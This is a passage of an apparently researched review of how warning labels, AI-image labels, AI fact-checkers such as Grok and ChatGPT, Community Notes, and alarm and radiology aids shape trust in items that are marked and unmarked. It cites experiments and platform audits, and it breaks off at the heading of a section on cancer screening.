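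On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the rated accuracy of a false headline by 0.032, while ratings of untagged headlines rose by 0.011. The rise was about the same for true and false untagged headlines. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the tag or didn't understand it. The treatment group was still slightly better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones, which researchers call discernment. The gap between average ratings for true and false headlines was 0.33 in the treatment group and 0.31 in the control group.

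The second experiment had 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content on social media. They said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was now a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture. Participants read in the instructions that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75 percent of the headlines. One group saw "FALSE" stamps on three quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

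| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamps made people less willing to share the false headlines that carried them and more willing to share the false headlines that didn't. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the second effect. Participants' explanations fit the model. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0 percent of those who also saw "TRUE" stamps.

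Trusting the unstamped headlines more was reasonable, because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines in the group with only "FALSE" stamps were true, compared with half of the full set. The harm was limited to the four unstamped false headlines. Across all the false headlines, average willingness to share fell from 29.8 percent to about 21 percent with "FALSE" stamps alone and to 17 percent with both kinds of stamp.

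Warnings helped overall because most of the false headlines had one. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third had one, warnings would increase both the average belief in fake news and its spread. This assumes that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same size as warnings become rarer, though they acknowledge that it could shrink if people realise that most headlines go unchecked. They also point out that even a headline that eventually gets a warning circulates without one at first. According to a leaked 2017 email, Facebook took more than three days to add its tag after fact-checkers disputed a story. Misleading stories that aren't plainly false may never get a warning, so they could benefit from the lack of one for as long as they circulate.

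The "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked, an effect the model doesn't predict. The rate fell from 40.9 to 35.2 percent. People may have worried about how it would look to share an unstamped story when others had been stamped "TRUE". A news outlet would therefore lose readers under such a scheme if fact-checkers never checked its accurate stories.

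The "TRUE" stamps are the closest match in these studies to an AI verifier's approval. In the model, an explicit approval raises belief much more than a missing warning does (to 90 rather than 63 percent in the example), but in the experiment the two had effects of similar size on willingness to share. Pennycook and colleagues put "TRUE" stamps only on true headlines, so they did not measure the effect of stamping a false one. A wrong "accurate" from an AI checker would plausibly mislead people at least as much as a missing warning, but this is an inference from experiments that mostly tested warnings. Those experiments apply more directly to tools such as AI code reviewers that comment only on faults, because a file without comments is ambiguous in the same way as an unstamped headline, although programmers may respond differently from people scrolling through headlines.

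### Labels on AI-generated images

An AI label shows an image's origin but not whether the post is true, because real photographs and AI images can each illustrate true or false claims. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether labelling some media would produce an "implied un-manipulated effect", making the rest look genuine. Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect.

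An experiment must include both labelled and unlabelled images to test how labels on some affect trust in the rest. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings and found that labels generally reduced belief in the posts. All its images were AI-generated and misleading, so the experiment could not show how labels affect trust in real photographs.

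In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) ran such a test with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had real photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

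Both labels lowered this rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth the size of that drop. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011).

If labels make people trust real photographs more, that is a benefit, and the harm comes only from greater trust in AI images that the labeling missed. The experiment was too small to show whether labels affect the two kinds of image differently, since the difference between 0.024 and 0.011 could easily be due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of 15 percentage points, several times larger than either figure. Their participants were also young and skilled at using the internet, and only about 2 percent were 55 or older.

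*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports this with a much larger sample. In its two experiments, 11,044 participants evaluated political news posts. When only some AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe and share a post, even when its claims were true. A reader who sees an AI label may therefore reject the whole post, although the label applies only to the picture.

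#### When a real photograph makes a false claim more believable

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, examined this confusion by varying the picture and the claim separately. Each of their 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw a label on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the images were mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones were labelled "AI-Generated".

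People seem to have used the labels as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true, rather than as a prompt to think harder about every post. In the groups with labels, participants were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with human-made images. The published estimates imply that labels raised the odds of correctly rejecting a false claim by about a quarter when the image was AI-made, and lowered them by about 15 percent when it was human-made.

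Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of this ability, was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The labels gave no information about whether a claim was true, because half the claims were true whichever kind of image they came with. If realistic AI images accompany false news more often than true news on real platforms, the shortcut would work better there than in the experiment.

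When every label was correct, an unlabelled image was human-made. Participants erred by treating correct information about an image's origin as evidence about whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels may draw attention to the dangers of AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

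People kept relying on the labels even when a third of them were wrong. Participants in the mislabelling group were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than those in the correctly labelled group. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that labels make people more likely to fall for false claims with unlabelled AI images. The comparison only partly supports this, since participants might have done worse because some AI images lacked a warning, even if the missing label did not make those images more convincing.

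Participants' suspicions were a poor guide to how accurate the labels were. In the correctly labelled group, 67 percent said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none, compared with 72 percent in the mislabelling group, where there were several. The question may have prompted some of these answers. About three quarters of the people who had seen labels still wanted them on real platforms.

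### Experiments that found little or no spillover

Other researchers looked for a change in trust in items without labels and found no clear one. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, tested AI labels on political images in two online experiments. In the first, labels made people think that humans had contributed less to an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels didn't affect whether people believed the image was truthful or whether they said they would engage with it.

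Their second experiment tested whether seeing labelled AI images made later, unlabelled AI images look more human-made. The total effect was close to zero. They attribute this to two opposing reactions that cancelled out. People took a missing label as a sign that an image was authentic, but seeing labelled images also made them more suspicious in general. The balance between these reactions could shift with the audience or the wording of the label, so labelling some images might increase or decrease trust in the rest, depending on the setting.

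Corrections written by ordinary users also had no detectable effect on how accurate people rated other posts. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Six were false, and in the treatment groups four of these had a short user comment correcting them, with or without a link to a fact-check. On a scale from 0 to 3, the rated accuracy of the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 when the comments had no link and fell by 0.06 when they had one. Neither change was statistically significant, and ratings of the true posts barely changed.

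The effect is likely to be weaker here than with official warnings, because a stranger's comment on one post does not suggest that anybody has checked the others. The corrections also had little effect on the posts they appeared under, lowering rated accuracy by 0.01 to 0.16. But the experiment can't rule out a small spillover. The gain of 0.011 that Pennycook and colleagues found would be about 0.03 on this scale, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.04 that the published results imply.

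Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on text headlines and found no effect on unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite this as another null result and suggest that misinformation in pictures may affect people differently from misinformation in text.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What marked an item | What people judged | Effect on marked items | Effect on unmarked items |
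|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, 2017 | "Disputed" tag on half of false headlines | Accuracy, 0 to 1 | −0.032 | +0.011 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, second experiment | Red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of false headlines | Willingness to share | −13.7 points | +6.4 points for false headlines, +3.6 for true |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on half of AI images | Whether the event happened, 0 to 1 | About −0.09 | +0.019 |
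| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | "AI-Generated" on all or two thirds of AI images | Whether the claim was true | Less belief in true and false claims | More belief in false claims with human-made images |
| Sanderson and colleagues | AI labels on political images | Human involvement in making the image | Lower | Close to zero |
| Altay and colleagues | User comments under four of six false posts | Accuracy, 0 to 3 | −0.01 to −0.16 | No clear change |

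A label that people don't notice can't affect their trust in anything else. When Pennycook and colleagues replaced the small "Disputed" tag with a red stamp and explained it, the share of participants who thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines rose from 21.5 to 38.3 percent. The effects on marked and unmarked headlines both grew, and the effect on unmarked headlines remained about a third as large as the effect on marked ones. The researchers also switched from asking about accuracy to asking about sharing, so the stamp may account for only part of the increase.

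Outside such experiments, many readers may not notice where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Participants were bad at recalling the picture's origin afterwards, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. A missing label may not reassure readers who already suspect every picture.

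The effect of labels should also depend on what share of items people believe was checked. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had looked at 75 percent of the headlines, which would make a missing warning strong evidence that a headline was true. If every participant had followed the model and assumed error-free fact-checkers, belief in an unmarked headline would have risen from 50 to 80 percent. Someone who sees a few AI labels in a feed doesn't have such a figure. But neither Pennycook and colleagues nor Pawelczyk and colleagues varied the stated coverage while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation comes from the model and these studies did not test it directly.

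Results also depend on what the survey asks, because a label can change what people think about the origin of a picture or text without changing whether they believe it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), tested policy arguments with a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, or with no label. Nearly 95 percent of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the arguments changed their views, how accurate they thought the messages were, or whether they would share them. Readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a photograph is convincing largely because of where it came from. An AI label that doesn't change belief in the labelled item is unlikely to have much effect on trust in the items around it.

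This helps reconcile some of the findings, but not all. Sanderson and colleagues found no effect of labels on belief in political images, while Höltervennhoff and colleagues and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels reduced belief in news posts, including true ones. The results may differ because a picture attached to a specific factual claim gives readers something to reject. In most of these studies, researchers asked participants to judge posts one after another, which probably made them more alert to labels and accuracy than people are when scrolling.

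### How much AI content platforms label

Whether labels do more good than harm depends heavily on how many AI images get one, and platforms leave many unlabelled. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third.

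Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

In the German experiment, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by between 0.011, the estimate for those images alone, and 0.019, the estimate for all unlabelled images. On those figures, labels reduce average belief in AI images only if platforms label more than about 11 to 17 percent of them. Instagram labels 14 percent, which is within that range, and the other four platforms label well above it. This threshold is only a rough estimate, because half of the AI images in the experiment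 had labels, and people who rarely see a label may read less into its absence. The true increase for unlabelled AI images could also be zero, in which case labelling any share of AI images would lower average belief in them.

These coverage figures may also be too high for images meant to deceive. Platforms often rely on uploaders to declare that they used AI, or on hidden data that the AI tool adds to the file. A deceptive uploader won't declare it, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that taking a screenshot is enough to remove the hidden data. The unlabelled images could therefore include a disproportionate share of the harmful ones. In the model, a missing label would then be weaker evidence of authenticity than a reader would infer from the average coverage alone.

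The gaps also depend on which tool made the image. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that in the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Few readers would know that a missing label on LinkedIn is therefore quite good evidence that a picture didn't come straight from an OpenAI tool, but much weaker evidence that it didn't come from Meta's.

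Many places now require labels on AI-generated content or soon will. China has required them on text, audio, images and video since September 2025. In the European Union, transparency rules under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Deepfakes must now have a label, and AI-generated or altered content must carry marks that software can detect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules, so both of Indicator's audits were too early to show any improvement. Indicator lists California, India, South Korea and Vietnam among the other places that have approved rules or are about to apply them.

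Labelling more AI images would protect people from more of them, but it would also give people more reason to trust whatever remains unlabelled. Some of it could still be AI-generated even if every company obeyed the law, because the European rules often require a visible label only for contentious content. In the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, most participants seemed to want labels on all AI images.

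Platforms could instead label authentic pictures, as the "TRUE" stamps did for verified headlines. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos when the file's hidden data confirm it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label alongside AI labels to see whether it keeps people from trusting unmarked images too much. The test should include real photographs with false captions. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people became more likely to believe such posts because the picture had no AI label, and a label confirming that the picture was genuine might make the false caption even more convincing.

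## AI fact-checks: reader experiments and records from X

A fact-check gives a verdict on the claim itself, which an AI label does not. Anyone can now get such a verdict from a chatbot, and on X, formerly Twitter, it usually arrives within about a minute. Experiments show that these verdicts, even wrong ones, can change what readers believe. But in the best-known experiment the AI never called a false claim true, and later experiments haven't clearly measured how such false approvals affect readers. Approvals are common on X, where the built-in chatbot, Grok, calls posts true about as often as it calls them false.

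### An experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, and some could click to reveal it. The researchers ran this part in March 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, so the results on the model's accuracy are out of date, but readers' reactions may still be informative.

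To get the answers, the researchers told ChatGPT they had seen each claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

Discernment on the belief question fell by 4.5 percentage points when people saw these answers, though the drop could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). The effect on sharing was close to zero. The table compares people who saw every answer with people who saw none, for each verdict.

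| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Significant change in belief | Significant change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | None reported | +11.1 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | None reported | None reported |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 points | None reported |
| False | True | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 points | +9.8 points |
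| False | False | 18 | None reported | None reported |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the differences reflect the effect of the answers. But they had not planned this breakdown, and some rows cover very few headlines. The two significant changes in belief account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

Participants could have learned more from ChatGPT's answers than they did. Someone who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52 percent because it counts every "unsure" as an error. In this set, however, 13 of the 15 headlines that received an "unsure" were true. Participants don't seem to have noticed this pattern, because they would then have believed those 13 more as well. They may instead have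 reacted to phrases such as "It is possible that", which often appeared in the unsure answers and which a reader could take as mild support. Participants also had to decide on the spot and could not refer the claim for a proper check.

The AI didn't label any false headline as true, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a false approval. An explicit "true" might raise belief in a false headline by more than the 9 points that "unsure" did, but this is uncertain because the three correct "true" verdicts had no significant effect on belief.

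#### People who chose to see the answers

About half of the participants who could click for an answer viewed nearly all the fact-checks, and the rest viewed only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who viewed its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. This difference doesn't show that correct fact-checks made people believe false headlines, because participants chose which answers to see. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong. Belief discernment differed by only 0.3 points in the randomised comparison between everyone who could click for answers and everyone who saw no fact-checks.

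#### Fact-checks written by people

Another group saw fact-checks written by people, and their discernment was 18 points higher than among people who saw no fact-checks. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, which they believed 15.6 points more often, while their belief in false headlines hardly changed.

Other differences between the groups complicate this comparison of people and AI. Each human fact-check opened with a clear, correct verdict and then commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT gave a clear, correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers added the group shown human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the others, because reviewers of the paper asked for it, so participants were not randomly assigned between that group and the one without fact-checks. Still, the result suggests that readers gained most from having true stories confirmed,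 which ChatGPT did only three times.

### Newer experiments and the missing case

Current models seem to answer "unsure" less often than older ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), models judged whether images presented as legal evidence were AI-generated. They answered "unsure" in only 9 of 5,600 cases, or 0.2 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for people. ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, was unsure about 15 of 40 headlines. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that nearly always gives a verdict will wrongly approve some items that a more cautious model would have marked "unsure".

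NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 false news claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test in which chatbots did much better on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about AI-generated images of Earth before and after publishing an article that debunked the images. Grok and one Gemini model later used the article to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

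Few experiments have tested how readers are affected when an AI fact-check calls a false claim true. *Show me the evidence* (2026) comes close. Participants judged eight claims using an AI verdict, a stated level of certainty and the underlying evidence, and some also saw an explanation. The researchers balanced true and false verdicts, and correct and incorrect ones, so the set should include about two false claims that the AI called true. With so few, it would be hard to separate the effect of the verdict from the peculiarities of the claims. Every group saw a verdict, so the study can show how explanations affect readers but not whether a wrong "true" leaves them worse off than no check.

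*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a design better suited to that question. Participants estimated the probability that each claim was true before and after seeing the AI's answer, which gives a baseline for each person. This method would measure how much a false approval changes people's beliefs if it were applied to false claims that the AI calls true.

In other experiments, AI fact-checks helped readers on average. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, surveyed 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity, an AI search tool. AI fact-checks can help on average and still do harm on the claims that the AI gets wrong, as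 the breakdown of ChatGPT's verdicts shows.

Studies of political audiences disagree about who responds to AI fact-checks. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI labels worked better on Republicans than labels from independent fact-checkers. The 1,450 participants saw invented posts endorsing real but mostly false statements by Donald Trump. Fact-check labels of all kinds reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 points from a baseline of 57.5 percent. Attitudes to AI may have changed between the two studies. The first also measured belief while the second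 measured engagement, and someone can stop reposting a claim and still believe it.

#### Detectors that call an image authentic

A detector that calls a fake photograph authentic also gives a false approval. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, had 292 people in the United Kingdom judge images and then showed them a commercial detector's verdict. Participants changed their answers in 34 percent of cases for less realistic images and 41 percent for more realistic ones. They were more likely to change an answer they had felt unsure of.

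The researchers chose this detector because it was right about every image in the study, so the experiment can't show what happens when a detector is wrong. The results do suggest that a wrong verdict would have the most influence when people are already unsure or the fake is realistic. The net harm could be smaller than that influence implies, since many unsure people would have misjudged the image anyway. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested wrong AI labels, but leaving an AI image unlabelled is different from having a detector declare it authentic. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) concludes that researchers still need controlled experiments to establish whether detectors improve people's judgement of deepfake videos.

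### What Grok calls true

X users can tag Grok in a reply to any post and ask whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Renault and colleagues, in the latest version of their study, counted 1,555,275 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. In an earlier version, based on 100 posts, the gap was wider, at 54.5 percent for Grok and 64.0 percent among the fact-checkers.

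Grok-3 therefore came close to the professionals' level of agreement, but the professionals often disagreed about these posts. The figure also doesn't separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections.

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, provides a rough way to separate them. Users write short notes on misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays those that people with differing views find helpful. Citing the first version of the Renault study, Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that Grok and Perplexity judged 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had flagged as misleading to be true.

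Wack and Warren's data from early 2026 imply a similar rate. Grok called about 19 percent of posts with a displayed note true, counting only posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Some of these "true" verdicts may be right, because a note can add missing context to a post whose main claim is correct. Wack and Warren classed 37.4 percent of the displayed notes on the posts Grok called true as being about context or minor details. Leaving those out reduces the rate to roughly 12 percent. Grok may do worse on posts without a displayed note, because a note needs broad agreement to appear and so may tend to cover clearer cases.

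Wack and Warren also measured how often Grok approves posts in general. They took a random 10 percent of the requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", then excluded deleted posts and replies to other posts. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the remaining posts and called 51.4 percent of those true. The researchers had Perplexity judge a sample, and it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts, not counting claims it couldn't resolve, which leaves about one in six approvals doubtful. The real error rate could be lower, since Perplexity also makes mistakes, or higher, since both models may accept the same false claim.

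Grok's verdicts are usually hard to check. Only 30.4 percent of its answers included a link or named a source, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence.

### The missing "true" verdict in Community Notes

Community Notes, by contrast, never displays a confirmation. Contributors can mark a post as "not misleading", but the scoring code keeps such notes off the post however highly people rate them. X stopped giving these notes a rating status in March 2022, after finding that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed, and its documentation describes plans to make the notes eligible for display. Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 27.3 percent of all notes on those posts.

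Wack and Warren argue that withholding these verdicts also does harm, because people can be misled by doubting true claims as well as by believing false ones. They cite a review of 67 experimental articles which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. If about half of the posts that users question are true, a system that only issues warnings can't help with half of their doubts. Professional fact-checkers leave a similar gap, since only 8 percent of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true".

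The human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment support this argument, because they improved discernment almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines. On X, by contrast, the absence of a warning note gives readers little reason to believe a post, because so few posts get one. In Wack and Warren's sample, 98.4 percent of the posts that Grok called true and 93.0 percent of those it called false had no displayed note. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, the absence of a note would raise the odds that a post is true by only about 6 percent.

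Some confirmations would also be wrong. Suppose a wrong confirmation does five times as much harm as a correct one does good. By a rule from signal detection theory, confirmations are then worthwhile only if fewer than one in six are wrong. Perplexity disputed about that share of Grok's approvals. If a wrong confirmation did only as much harm as a correct one does good, Grok's approvals would easily be worthwhile. The right ratio depends on the subject, since wrongly confirming a claim about a medicine could do far more harm than wrongly confirming one about a football transfer.

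A confirming note might be more reliable than Grok's verdict, because it would have to satisfy raters who usually disagree with each other. Raters marked the confirming notes in the sample as helpful more often than the warnings (60.6 versus 50.0 percent), though across all notes since 2023 the warnings did slightly better. These ratings don't measure accuracy. Even a literally correct confirmation could mislead readers who take "true" as approval of a post that leaves out important context. Wack and Warren acknowledge this risk and propose testing confirmations before relying on them. The tests should include wrong confirmations, since the benefit of correct ones is already better documented.

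AI systems would probably write many of the confirmations. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. People seem to like such notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) posted 1,614 notes written by their own AI system and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale of helpfulness. The advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, which is harder to check against established sources. These scores measure how helpful people found a note, and a well-written note can seem helpful even if it is wrong.

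The rating process also doesn't stop every mistake from spreading. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a since-deleted tweet. This was a false rejection of a genuine video, but a screenshot of a mistaken confirmation could spread in the same way.

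### What the records can't show about belief

The records from X contain users' questions and Grok's answers, but not what anyone believed before or after reading them. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the verdicts. Many users may not have wanted a verdict, since an AI classifier judged 24.4 percent of the requests to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Even if a user repeated a wrong verdict from Grok, the record wouldn't show whether the user already believed the claim or would otherwise have looked it up.

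Most people who see a post don't ask Grok about it, and few of them see its reply to someone who does. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. About 77 percent of users invoked Grok just once, and its replies typically reached only small audiences. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people a wrong approval misleads. A single reply can still reach a large audience if someone shares it.

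Records from X might show whether Grok's answers reduce checking by others. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. If Grok caused the shortfall, its answers may be replacing some of the checks that could have caught its mistakes. But anything else that changed on X at the same time could also explain it. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline and do not claim to have shown that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts and found that the use of Grok did not predict how much correction activity followed. However, they could not compare posts on which Grok had wrongly approved a claim with similar posts that nobody had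 asked it about.

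## Alarms and medical scans: what people do when the machine reports nothing

Researchers who study alarms and medical scans can show people the same gauge or X-ray with and without a machine's help, a comparison that the records from X don't allow. In many of these systems, an alarm that doesn't sound or a scan that the software leaves unmarked counts as approval. A miss in this literature is a false acceptance, and a false alarm is a false rejection.

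Radiologists miss many more cancers when a machine has wrongly reported nothing. But false alarms also do harm. In the largest trial of AI in breast screening, radiologists did far less reading, with no sign that more cancers were missed.

### Two responses to an alarm

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm tells people to, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alarm sounds. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying, while one who stops watching the road because no warning has sounded is relying on the system.

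In principle, compliance should depend on how often an alarm signals a real fault, and reliance on how often silence means there is no fault. If an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a fault, its operator should double-check each alarm but can safely ignore the gauge when the alarm is silent. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students. Each used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded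 falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. An alarm in the third group was therefore right as often as silence in the fourth, 40 times out of 72.

| Type of alarm | Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | Average time to respond to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

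Students whose alarm often gave false alarms did worse at the task than students whose alarm missed most faults and students who had no alarm. The last two groups did about equally well.

The false alarms also affected both responses. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to correct alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately, even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, which suggests they kept checking the gauge when they had no need to. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose alarm missed most faults still responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

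The results from Dixon and colleagues are the main challenge to the idea that false approvals do more harm than false rejections. They suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so may damage trust in the whole system. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A verifier that rejects fewer outputs might not have this effect.

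The experiment also made misses unusually easy to guard against. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake their alarm made, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had responded correctly. They went along with only 5 percent of the misses, compared with 35 percent of the false alarms. Someone reading an AI-checked document rarely knows how many errors the AI misses and may never find out, so misses could do much more harm in that setting.

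Relying less on an alarm can even help if the alarm sometimes misses hazards. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) describes an earlier simulator study in which drivers did better with false alarms than with perfect alarms. The drivers who had false alarms had learned to ignore the system, so they were less affected when it missed a hazard.

Radiologists seem to distinguish between positive and negative verdicts better than the students did. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* asked them to estimate the chance of cancer from a computer's verdict. They took the computer's false-alarm rate into account when it reported cancer, but not when it reported none. Ignoring the rate after a negative verdict is nearly correct when cancer is rare. Suppose 1 percent of women have cancer and the software misses a tenth of the cancers.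 If its false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of cancer after a positive verdict falls from 8 to 2 percent, while the chance after a negative one rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

### When the software doesn't mark a cancer

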